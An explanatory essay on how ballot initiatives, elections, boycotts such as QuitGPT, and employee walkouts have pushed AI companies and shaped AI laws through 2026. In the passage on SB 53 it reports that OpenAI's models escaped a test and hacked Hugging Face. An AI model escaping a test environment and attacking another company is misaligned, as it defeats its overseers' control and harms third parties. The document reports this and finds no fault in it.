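In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to keep children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. A week later the bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, filed a ballot initiative that reused much of its language. Since the legislature had already passed the bill, the initiative was mainly a threat to the governor and the companies that had lobbied him.

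In December OpenAI filed a rival initiative that largely repeated existing law. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026), both measures provided that whichever got more "yes" votes would win. Voters who wanted some protection might therefore have chosen OpenAI's weaker measure. They might also have rejected both, since Klaus and colleagues note that Californians tend to vote "no" when in doubt. OpenAI had thus made Common Sense's threat less likely to succeed without having to persuade anyone that chatbots were safe.

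OpenAI and Common Sense merged their ballot measures on 9 January 2026. OpenAI accepted independent safety audits, age checks and limits on emotional manipulation, which went well beyond its own proposal. Common Sense dropped its proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk. OpenAI's concessions are fairly good evidence that the threat of an initiative influenced the company, although it was also facing a lawsuit from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT.

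Other child-safety groups attacked the deal. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy objected that Common Sense had negotiated alone. He added that campaigners usually start with a very strong initiative and use it to bargain with the legislature, whereas this one was already a compromise. Later changes would have needed a two-thirds vote in the legislature. In *Senator Padilla Applauds Progress on Chatbot Regulations*, Senator Steve Padilla welcomed the measure's content but opposed writing it into the state constitution, and urged the legislature to act quickly instead. The California Secretary of State lists 874,641 required signatures for a constitutional amendment. News reports on the measure gave 546,651, which is the figure for an ordinary law.

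By 12 February the campaign groups Encode and Fairplay had welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with the measure (Fairplay, 2026). In March another coalition was still asking the company to withdraw the measure fully. EPIC (2026), a privacy group in that coalition, complained that it would limit families' ability to sue.

The legislature then passed Adam's Law, named after Raine, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It requires independent audits, parental controls, and risk assessments before a companion chatbot is released. Families can sue over some violations, and companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable steps against romantic role-play with children. The law is tougher than the merged initiative on some of the points where critics had found the initiative weak.

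The ballot threat is much harder to credit here than in 2018. The sponsors had stopped their campaign about seven months before Newsom signed the law, so legislators no longer had a measure to head off. Newsom had also promised a new bill when he vetoed the old one, and Common Sense had said, before filing anything, that it would return to the legislature in 2026. The initiative did shape the law's text, however. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the bill as building on the framework the initiative proposed.

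Companies also shaped the law. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports tense negotiations with OpenAI that also involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic, which bars users under 18, successfully argued for an exemption from most of the duties, though companies with such a ban must still check users' ages. Raine's death probably did more than the initiative to produce such lopsided votes. His parents campaigned for the law, and legislators of both parties spoke about their own children at the signing.

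Other Californians filed initiatives that dealt more directly with frontier AI. One would have let a state commission slow or stop development of a model it suspected of posing a catastrophic risk. An East Bay man filed two others, which would have created new watchdogs for AI companies, but withdrew them in February 2026 and blamed "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". According to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had asked the state's campaign watchdog to investigate his connections. He also said he had never intended a serious campaign. Qualifying a measure typically costs millions of dollars, so companies had little reason to bargain with someone who had no money to collect signatures.

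### Data centres, the midterms and industry money

Local voters have had more success against data centres than national campaigns have had against AI models. A council can often stop a project with one vote on land or water, its members may hold their seats by a few hundred votes, and people who would live next to the site care strongly about the outcome. Tucson's council voted unanimously against a large data centre project in August 2025 after residents packed its meetings. By then, Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, had counted $64 billion of American data centre projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed.

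In November 2025, voters in Georgia removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates electricity prices and replaced them with Democrats, who each won more than 60% of the vote. Data centres' demand for power was an issue in the campaign, but household bills had already risen repeatedly, and many people would have voted the same way even if no new data centres had been built. A developer that loses a site can also build elsewhere without changing how it tests its models. Such opposition makes AI more expensive, but it wins a safety commitment only if someone who can call it off asks for one.

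The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors worried, among other things, that this victory might slow data centre construction. Their worry doesn't show that voters chose candidates because of AI. Public concern about AI also doesn't translate directly into votes. When Klaus and colleagues asked Californians in 2025 about family members using AI for companionship, 46% were concerned and 43% were not. An organiser building another Anti-Saloon League would need to know how many of the 46% would abandon their party over the issue.

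Companies and their executives have also made electoral threats. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposed state AI laws. In the district with 100,000 voters, advertisements that persuaded 2,500 of the incumbent's supporters to switch to the challenger would hurt her as much as all 5,000 single-issue voters backing the challenger instead of splitting evenly. The advertisements can attack her over taxes or crime without mentioning AI, so the industry doesn't need voters to share its views on regulation. A committee can also show a legislator how much money it has to spend, whereas a voters' group has no way to show her how its members voted.

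The industry spends on both sides. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The money may protect a legislator from Leading the Future's advertisements, but it also makes it harder to tell whether she is responding to voters or to another company's funding.

### AI law in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.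 Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Evidence of voter pressure | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | Weak | An expert report, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill |
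| Adam's Law, California | Signed in September | Moderate: an initiative, later halted | A teenager's death, lawsuits, company lobbying |
| RAISE Act, New York | In force from January 2027 | Weak | California's example |
| SB 315, Illinois | In force from January 2027 | Weak | California's example |
| Three federal proposals | Not enacted | Unclear | Incidents, state laws |
| British AI bill | Not government policy yet | Weak | Lobbying of parliamentarians, a cyberattack |

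Klaus and colleagues trace SB 53 to a report by independent scholars the state had asked for advice. Newsom had vetoed SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. He was in his last term as governor when he signed SB 53, so Californians couldn't vote him out of that office. He may have cared about his image with voters elsewhere, but nobody made a public bargain like Mactaggart's with the legislature.

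Incidents have changed at least one company's position. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the request came after OpenAI's own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In September Newsom signed more laws on the oversight of AI companies, including one that requires the state to write rules for independent evaluators. Anthropic supported these laws, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026).

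By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Americans can't pass a federal law by ballot initiative, so voters who want one of these bills have to threaten members' seats. Both the election and a series of AI incidents had given members reasons to act by December, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

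In Britain the campaign group ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians by December 2025 to call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. It did so largely by meeting them and explaining the risks, which is an appeal rather than a threat. Some of its best-known supporters sit in the House of Lords, where voters can't remove them. ControlAI also helps people write to their MPs, and an MP with a small majority might read a few hundred such letters as a warning. But support from individual members doesn't commit the government. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated international principles should come first. Burnham plans to seek them through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, so an MP who wants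 to satisfy worried constituents can point to those talks without voting for anything.

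## Boycotts and campaigns against companies

When legislators won't act, campaigners can take their demands to companies. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, did so after it failed to get the Senate to raise fuel economy standards. "We're going now to the customers," its director announced. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) calls this approach private politics. Campaigners don't need to win a legislative majority, but they usually get a promise from the company rather than a law.

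A boycott can reduce a company's sales and damage its reputation with customers, recruits, business partners and investors. The Rainforest Action Network, which campaigned against logging in old forests, avoided the word "boycott" because it found lost sales too hard to demonstrate to companies. Instead, it attacked their brands through "Days of Action" with up to 100 demonstrations each.

Bad publicity can also draw politicians' attention. If investors expect hearings or new rules, the company may have to pay more to raise money. It may also lose some support in government. *Blacklisted Benefactors* found that politicians returned more of a company's donations after a boycott.

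### The activist's offer

In Baron and Diermeier's model, an activist chooses a target and makes it an offer with three parts: a demand, a reward for meeting it and a harm for refusing. The reward could be public praise, a seal of approval or a believable promise to leave the company alone. Let π(x₀) be the company's profit if it carries on as before and π(x_D) its profit if it meets the demand. With a reward worth r and a harm of h, it should agree when

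π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h.

The demand must cost the company no more than the threatened damage and the reward combined. For example, campaigners who threaten $10 million in damage and offer a reward worth $2 million could win a change that costs $12 million.

The earlier decision rule left the target guessing whether the group would act. Here the target can be sure of it, because the activist runs many campaigns and would lose its reputation by backing down. The activist is the one who has to guess, since some companies refuse on principle whatever it costs them. Let s be the chance that the company will respond to incentives. The activist's expected gain is

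s × (value of the change − cost of the reward) − (1 − s) × cost of the harm.

The activist pays for the reward only if the company gives in, and for the harm only if the company refuses. The activist can therefore threaten a company that will probably give in with a great deal of harm at little expected cost. Baron and Diermeier work out the best campaign for simple cost functions in which each extra dollar of reward or harm costs more to deliver than the last. Their formulas give the following offers for made-up values of those costs.

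| Chance that the company is responsive | Harm threatened | Reward offered | Cost of the demand to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.5m | $2m | $4.5m |
| 50% | $10m | $2m | $12m |
| 80% | $40m | $2m | $42m |

In the model, a company gets bigger demands if it gives in easily or if its practices are already good. An AI developer that advertises its concern for safety should therefore expect protesters to demand more of it than of a developer that has always ignored them, and it has a reason to look more stubborn than it is.

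Activists also have to choose which company to approach. Timber firms sell to other businesses and have little to fear from shoppers, so the Rainforest Action Network (RAN) went to their customers. Kinko's, a chain of copy shops, quickly agreed to stop buying products made from old-growth timber. Home Depot, the largest home improvement chain, agreed to phase it out. RAN then prepared advertisements against Home Depot's rival Lowe's, which agreed before any ran. Boise Cascade, a timber company that now faced losing part of its market, stopped logging in old-growth forests.

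A company that has conceded may even help the campaign, because it now has higher costs than its competitors and wants them to face the same costs. After Citigroup agreed to RAN's demands on lending, its chief executive offered to telephone Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, the next two targets, and urge them to do the same, and RAN accepted the offer.

### When a regulator might step in

Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017) adds a government to the analysis of boycotts. In the model, activists can start a boycott that hurts both them and the company for as long as it lasts. The company can end the boycott by changing its practices. A regulator can force the change but bears the cost of making and enforcing a rule. Each of the three would prefer that one of the others act first.

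If no regulator is likely to act, the company changes its practices to end or prevent a boycott, so the possibility of a boycott helps the activists and hurts the company. With an active regulator, the company changes its practices to avoid regulation, and the possibility of a boycott instead helps the company and hurts the activists. A regulator who can leave the work to activists has less reason to hurry, so the company gains time while the activists pay for the campaign.

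The model is consistent with activism against companies being generally more common in the United States and regulation more common in Europe. For AI campaigners, it suggests that a boycott is more useful where legislators aren't going to pass a law. An American boycott for outside testing of AI models could win testing that Congress wasn't going to require, or it could give members of Congress an excuse to wait before legislating.

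Customers also need another company to buy from. Egorov (2018) noted that when an airline has a passenger dragged off a flight, people announce on Twitter that they will boycott it, but such boycotts rarely materialize. Travellers often have only one or two airlines to choose from on their route.

### What boycotts do to sales

In July 2020 the head of Goya, a company that sells Latin American food, praised Donald Trump at the White House. Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded by urging people to buy more Goya products, which they called a "buycott". Reporters published over 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline, of which 18 mentioned the buycott. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023), based on the purchases of 33,486 households, reports that Goya's sales rose by 22% for two weeks and that the increase had vanished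 within three. Latino customers did not buy less. Only about 7% of American households bought Goya regularly and could stop, whereas people who weren't regular customers could still join the buycott.

A much larger dataset shows a similar pattern. BFI's *Consuming Values* (2026) summarises research by the economists Jacob Conway and Levi Boxell on 116 public stances that companies took on divisive issues such as abortion or race. Using records from a payment card network that covers about a fifth of American consumer spending, they compared each company's sales with those of thousands of others. After a stance that a quarter of consumers had heard about, people who agreed with the company spent about 19% more with it, and people who disagreed spent about 12% less. The effects faded but were still detectable a year later. On average, the company's revenue rose by 3% in the following month.

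A dispute over AI safety might go differently, because few people would buy a ChatGPT subscription to reward OpenAI for refusing to test its models. But a boycott without an opposing camp may also get less attention. The University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* describes a study of store visits in which bad news about a retailer's social or environmental conduct often reduced visits by less than one a day per store, and the drop nearly always lasted less than six weeks.

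People also overstate what they will do. Brayden King, a management professor who has long studied boycotts, says in Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* that consumers have "an empowered voice but weak behavioral will". King and colleagues found in purchasing records that people who said they were boycotting a company bought no less from it.

Some companies lose many customers to boycotts. In April 2023, conservatives began boycotting Bud Light beer after the brand worked with a transgender influencer. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) reports that sales fell by 28% over the next three months, and by more in Republican counties than in Democratic ones. Drinkers could easily switch to a similar beer.

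Tesla lost even more. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) compared new car registrations in Democratic and Republican counties before and after October 2022, when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, bought Twitter and became much more partisan. Democrats had been Tesla's best customers. The paper estimates that without Musk's politics, Tesla would have sold between 1 million and 1.26 million more cars in the United States by April 2025, or 67% to 83% more than it did. Nearly all of the lost buyers chose another company's electric or hybrid car. Most of them weren't making a threat, because they bought a different car out of dislike for Musk and didn't tell Tesla what it would have to do to get them back.

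### How often companies give in

King (2011) argues that companies give in to boycotts because they fear for their reputation, even if most boycotts barely affect sales. For *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, he searched five national newspapers for boycotts of American public companies between 1990 and 2005 and found 133, aimed at 189 targets. He then compared how each company's share price moved on the day of the announcement and the day after with the movement predicted by its usual relationship to the market.

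Boycotted companies' share prices fell by an average of 0.46%, which is $46 million for a company worth $10 billion. The results varied so much between companies that a manager couldn't count on a fall. Each earlier newspaper article about a boycott deepened the fall on the next day of coverage by about 0.6 percentage points. But most boycotts got very little coverage. The average target featured in fewer than one further article in the six months after the announcement.

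Boycotts run by large groups received over ten times as much further press coverage as those run by informal groups, and a celebrity's support nearly quadrupled further coverage. Neither the type of group nor a celebrity's support had a detectable effect on the first movement in the share price, which depended more on the company. Share prices fell less at first for companies near the top of *Fortune* magazine's list of the most admired, but these companies then attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as companies that weren't on the list.

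In King's earlier paper, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), 53 of the 144 companies sampled (37%) gave the boycotters at least some of what they wanted, according to a summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) gives a lower figure, about 25%, but it counts boycotts rather than companies. Companies were more likely to concede when the press covered the boycott heavily, especially if their reputation had recently declined. A recent fall in sales made no clear difference.

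Both figures come from boycotts covered by a national newspaper, and most boycotts never get that coverage. Baron (2003) suspected that a full list of attempts would show that most fail. But a full list of boycotts would also leave out the threats that worked best. Lowe's gave in before RAN acted publicly, so no newspaper search for boycotts would find that case. Baron compared such threats to the presidential veto, whose importance nobody can judge from the few bills that presidents veto.

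Suppose campaigners launch 160 boycotts. Newspapers cover 40, of which 12 succeed, and only 6 of the other 120 succeed. A researcher who relies on newspapers will report a success rate of 30%. If those 160 boycotts were the only threats anyone made, the true rate would be 18 in 160, or 11%. If another 100 companies had quietly given in to threats, the true rate would be 118 in 260, or 45%, but the newspaper coverage would be the same.

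Some concessions also don't change the practice that people complained about. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, studied 221 boycotts and found that companies responded by publicising their good works, which dilutes the bad press. King advises admired companies to settle early, before the coverage builds, but said in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue. Managers who know this may decide to wait rather than settle.

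### Cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups have run the longest series of corporate campaigns, which put escalating pressure on one company at a time to meet a stated demand. They want restaurants, hotels, food makers and supermarkets to stop buying eggs from hens in cages. They usually begin with a private letter and an offer to help find suppliers. If the company ignores them, they set a deadline and then go public with petitions, calls to its executives and protests outside its premises. They may also approach its investors and business partners. When the company signs a commitment, they end the campaign and praise the company.

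The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that The Humane League founded in 2016, has 84 member organisations in 72 countries and counts more than 3,000 corporate commitments (Open Wing Alliance, 2026). Managers who reject one group's demand can therefore expect to hear from others, and they have seen what happened to companies that refused before, which gives the coalition the kind of reputation that Baron and Diermeier's activist needs.

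Switching to cage-free eggs is also cheap. Tasting Table's *Chick-Fil-A Is Breaking Its Promise To Only Use Cage-Free Eggs By 2026* puts the extra cost at 1.6 cents per egg, or $800,000 a year for a chain that uses 50 million eggs annually. If a campaign could do $20 million of damage to the chain's reputation, the chain should sign once it thinks the chance of that is above 4%. It can also delay the expense. Chick-fil-A, an American fast-food chain, promised in 2016 to switch by 2026, so the managers who signed were praised immediately and left the cost to whoever held their jobs ten years later.

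Most companies whose cage-free egg commitments have come due say they fulfilled them. According to *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025), companies had fulfilled 92% of the commitments due by 2024, up from 89% a year earlier. Ethical Marketing News' *New Report* gives the number of companies covered as 1,147, which means about 90 had not fulfilled theirs.

When Carley Betts posted the figure on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader pointed out that it counts companies rather than hens, so it could mislead if large and small buyers comply at different rates. If the 90 or so companies that fell short bought a third of all the eggs, for example, only two-thirds of the eggs would be cage-free. The Open Wing Alliance also has conflicting interests in the number, since a high one makes its campaigns look effective and a low one gives it companies to shame.

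The 2025 deadlines are a harder test because more than 1,000 commitments fell due that year, including those of over 100 global companies. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reports that Kroger, a large American supermarket chain, missed its deadline. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) found that Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had removed their cage-free policies, while Hershey, Danone and Campbell's had completed the switch to cage-free eggs.

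Global companies have often kept their cage-free promises in the West but not in Asia, where most of the world's caged hens live. *Asia Left Behind* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a campaigners' press release, takes its figures from the companies' own reports. The hotel group IHG said that 99.2% of its US hotels complied in 2025, but none of those in Greater China did. Unilever reached 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America but only 7% in Asia and Oceania in 2023, and has said it will give up its worldwide goal. Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe, and Sodexo has set a 2035 deadline for some countries. Companies seem to have kept their promises where campaigners were strong, cage-free eggs were plentiful and the law was also moving against cages.

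Laws on cages make it hard to tell how much the campaigns achieved. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* cautions that the data on pledges don't prove that campaigners caused them. The European Union banned the barest cages from 2012, and ten American states have restricted cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens in recent years. Nearly half of the US flock is now cage-free, almost four times the share in 2016. Chick-fil-A blames bird flu for its delay and says it follows state law, so it will serve cage-free eggs in California and Colorado whether or not it keeps its pledge. Still, many companies promised to switch where no law required it, and Hershey had finished by 2022. The campaigns probably deserve a good part of the credit for those changes.

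### Copying the egg campaigns

Some people who worry about AI would like to repeat this success. The Midas Project, a watchdog group founded in 2024, took its approach from such campaigns. The approach is attractive because a few dozen full-time campaigners can get a large company to change without persuading a legislature or most of its customers, provided that they persist and choose a company with a reputation to protect. Frontier developers have well-known brands, compete for scarce staff and say publicly that safety matters to them.

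But a frontier developer is a harder target than a restaurant chain. An inspector can see whether a hen is in a cage, and a company can report what percentage of its eggs comply. Nobody can inspect a model for "safety" in that way, so campaigners would have to follow Schelling's advice and tie the demand to a visible act. They could ask a developer to let an outside group test every new model for 30 days before release, and to publish the group's findings. They could then report that a company had done so for four of its last five models, just as they now report companies' progress on cage-free eggs.

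Cost is a bigger obstacle. If a new model would earn $500 million a month, a 30-day delay could cost its developer up to $500 million. For a boycott threat to match that loss, managers would have to be certain that over 2 million people paying $20 a month would leave for a whole year. A developer also has to worry that rivals will use the delay to build a model that puts it out of business, a risk that a restaurant doesn't face when it changes the eggs it buys. Campaigners should therefore expect to win cheap commitments from AI companies, such as publishing test results, well before they win a pause.

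Customers who give up one frontier developer's chatbot will probably switch to another's, much as Tesla's lost customers bought other electric cars. This helps if campaigners want one company to match a rival's better policy, because the rival's gain adds to the pressure, but it doesn't slow the industry as a whole.

AI campaigners might avoid some of these problems by following the egg campaigns, which put most of their pressure on the businesses that buy eggs rather than on the farms, as RAN did with timber. They could ask banks, universities or hospital groups to buy only from developers that let outsiders test their models. A bank loses little by choosing one of two similar AI products over the other, and it has a valuable reputation to protect. If enough large buyers agreed, developers would lose business by refusing. Campaigns like this would still take time, and a ten-year deadline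 like those given to restaurants would be of little use because developers release new models every few months.

### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, the largest boycott of an AI company so far, began over politics rather than safety. A few dozen left-leaning activists in their teens and twenties launched it in early 2026, asking people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Donald Trump, and that the US immigration agency ICE screened job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation* reports that a video by the marketing professor Scott Galloway inspired the activists. Galloway argued that fewer subscriptions could unsettle the stock market, which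 might influence Trump.

The people the boycott would affect first were not the ones it was ultimately meant to influence. OpenAI couldn't take back a donation that Brockman had already made with his own money. The early reports, including Geo News' *'QuitGPT' explained* (2026), also didn't mention anything the company could do to get its customers back, so the boycott came without an assurance that they would return if it complied.

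One Instagram post about QuitGPT had more than 36 million views, and ABP Live's *Why Are People Boycotting ChatGPT?* names the actor Mark Ruffalo and the singer Katy Perry among the campaign's supporters. In mid-February the organisers had about 17,000 sign-ups. Their website later claimed 700,000 pledges, but Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* says nobody could verify that number. By early March the campaign claimed 1.5 million participants, and then 2.5 million. These later totals counted people who had "taken action", which could mean cancelling a subscription, signing up on the website or sharing a post.

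ChatGPT had nearly 900 million weekly users in December 2025, so even 2.5 million would be less than 0.3% of them. Most users don't pay, though, so a campaign that drew mainly on subscribers could do more damage than that percentage suggests. The table shows what the claims would be worth at $20 a month.

| People claimed | Yearly revenue lost if all paid and cancelled | If one in ten did |
|---|---|---|
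| 700,000 | $168m | $17m |
| 1.5 million | $360m | $36m |
| 2.5 million | $600m | $60m |

The last column may well be closer to the truth, given how little King's self-declared boycotters changed their shopping, but one in ten is a guess. OpenAI has not said how many people cancelled because of the boycott, and some who cancelled also had other reasons. Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, called Brockman's donation "the straw that broke the camel's back", but he was already annoyed by the chatbot's coding and its rambling answers.

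### The Pentagon agreement

The boycott grew quickly at the end of February. The Trump administration had asked AI companies to give the Pentagon access to their technology, and Anthropic had declined to allow unrestricted use. On 27 February OpenAI announced that it had reached an agreement with the Pentagon. On 28 February US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps.

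Unlike the pledges, this measured what people did, but its effect on revenue is still hard to estimate. If 100,000 Americans delete the app on an ordinary day, a jump of that size means 295,000 extra deletions. Many of those would have come from free users, who bring in little revenue and cost money to serve. Subscribers who delete the app keep paying until they cancel, and can still use ChatGPT in a browser. A one-day spike could also fade as fast as Goya's extra sales did.

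On 2 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced changes to the agreement and admitted that the company had rushed it. The new terms said that the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Press reports noted that the changes did not address autonomous weapons, which critics had also objected to. The word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that officials could describe as accidental.

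OpenAI rewrote a government contract within three days of announcing it, while it was losing customers to a competitor. The timing suggests that public anger contributed, but OpenAI was also under other pressure to change the contract. Its employees had signed a letter on the military use of AI, and lawyers had pointed out gaps in the original wording. Anthropic's refusal had also given people a standard to compare OpenAI with, and might have made OpenAI look bad even if no customers had left. Because all of this happened in the same few days, the timing can't show which pressure mattered most.

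OpenAI had already said that it opposed mass surveillance of Americans, so it gave up little by writing that position into the contract. Even a small expected loss of customers or staff would have justified the change, which makes it weak evidence that the boycott had much power. The change also did not address QuitGPT's original complaints, since Brockman's donation stood and the new terms dealt with the Pentagon, not ICE. The uninstalls most likely added to the pressure for a change that OpenAI's own staff and critics might have won without them.

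### After the amendment

QuitGPT continued after OpenAI changed the contract. In June, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described it as a youth-led campaign concerned about OpenAI's power, influence and ambitions. OpenAI was then considering selling shares to the public, which would give boycotters a new way to apply pressure, because investors might react to bad press as they did in King's data. But the wider complaint made it even harder to say what would satisfy the campaigners.

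In August, police arrested 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

In September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, called for a boycott that was about safety. Marcus (2026) argued in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* that the leading developers were doing something dangerous without the public's consent, and that neither they nor the government had a serious plan for the risks. He cited Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus doesn't worry much about extinction, but thinks the harms already justify a boycott.

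Marcus wants people to stop using generative AI altogether, so the money they withhold wouldn't go to another developer. This is much harder than boycotting one company. Baron and Diermeier observed that motorists can easily avoid one oil company's petrol but can hardly give up petrol, which is why activists usually pick a single firm. Someone who cancels only ChatGPT can switch to Claude or Gemini in a few minutes, but joining Marcus means doing without all of them, perhaps in a job where colleagues and competitors use them every day.

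## Threats by AI companies' own employees

A researcher who resigns may cost OpenAI far more than the $240 a year it loses when a customer cancels ChatGPT, because very few people know how to train frontier models. Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that the best of them can command billion-dollar pay packages. Scott Alexander, who often blogs about AI risk at Astral Codex Ten, argues that if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out, their company would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it to.

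### What researchers can withhold

If 100 researchers could delay a new model by 30 days by leaving, and the delay cost its developer $500 million, as in the earlier example of outside testing, each researcher would have as much leverage as about 20,000 subscribers. Researchers would also find it easier to act together than subscribers would, since they share offices and group chats and can find out who else is willing. One researcher in 100 might make a visible difference, unlike one customer in a boycott of a million, and her colleagues would notice if she didn't leave.

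Researchers also have more to lose than subscribers, who give up some convenience. A researcher could lose a very large salary and unvested shares. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so its employees now lose money if a strike drives the price down.

Job candidates also have some leverage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. His account flatters Anthropic, but Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, also thinks developers are scared that their staff will decide the company is the bad guy, which would make it harder to keep and hire people.

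In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) is more doubtful. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have plenty of talented applicants, so someone who quietly refuses a job there will make room for somebody else, who may care less about safety. Both views can be right, because a company that can easily replace one applicant would still struggle to replace 50 people who know how its latest training run works.

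This leverage may not last. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If AI took over enough of the 100 researchers' work that their departure set the company back six days instead of 30, the harm they could threaten would fall from $500 million to $100 million. Automation could briefly increase leverage instead, if AI did most of the work but the company could hardly do without a few people for the rest. Once AI can do all of the research, withholding their work will no longer give researchers any leverage.

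In May, Lovely expected full automation to take longer than the industry's more aggressive forecasts for 2026. In November the evaluation group METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research, and many people moved their forecasts earlier. Zvi wrote in *AI #194* that there was a real chance of full automation within a year. Managers who expect to need their researchers much less next year have a good reason to stall.

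### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology under a contract that press reports valued at $9 million or more. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology.

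The signatories warned that the project would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent, but they didn't say they would leave if Pichai refused. About a dozen employees then resigned over the project. In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A few days later Pichai published Google's AI Principles, in which the company promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms, but said it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas.

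The protest very probably caused this. Google's managers had sought and defended the contract, but they gave it up within about two months of the letter becoming public. The contract was tiny for a company with revenue of over $100 billion a year, so even a small risk of losing good engineers justified dropping it. That October, Google also withdrew from the competition for a much larger Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would comply with the principles.

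Still, the employees got less than they had asked for. Google finished the contract, and its pledge ruled out weapons but not all military work. The Pentagon lost little, since Palantir took over the project. Google could also rewrite its principles, and it removed the weapons pledge in 2025.

### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's staff made a much blunter threat in November 2023. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without explaining why in detail. Employees then circulated a letter saying they would quit unless the directors reinstated him. *OpenAI Basically Unionizes* (Wolfe, 2023) reported that 749 of the 770 employees had signed by the morning of 21 November. They included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who as a board member had helped to remove Altman.

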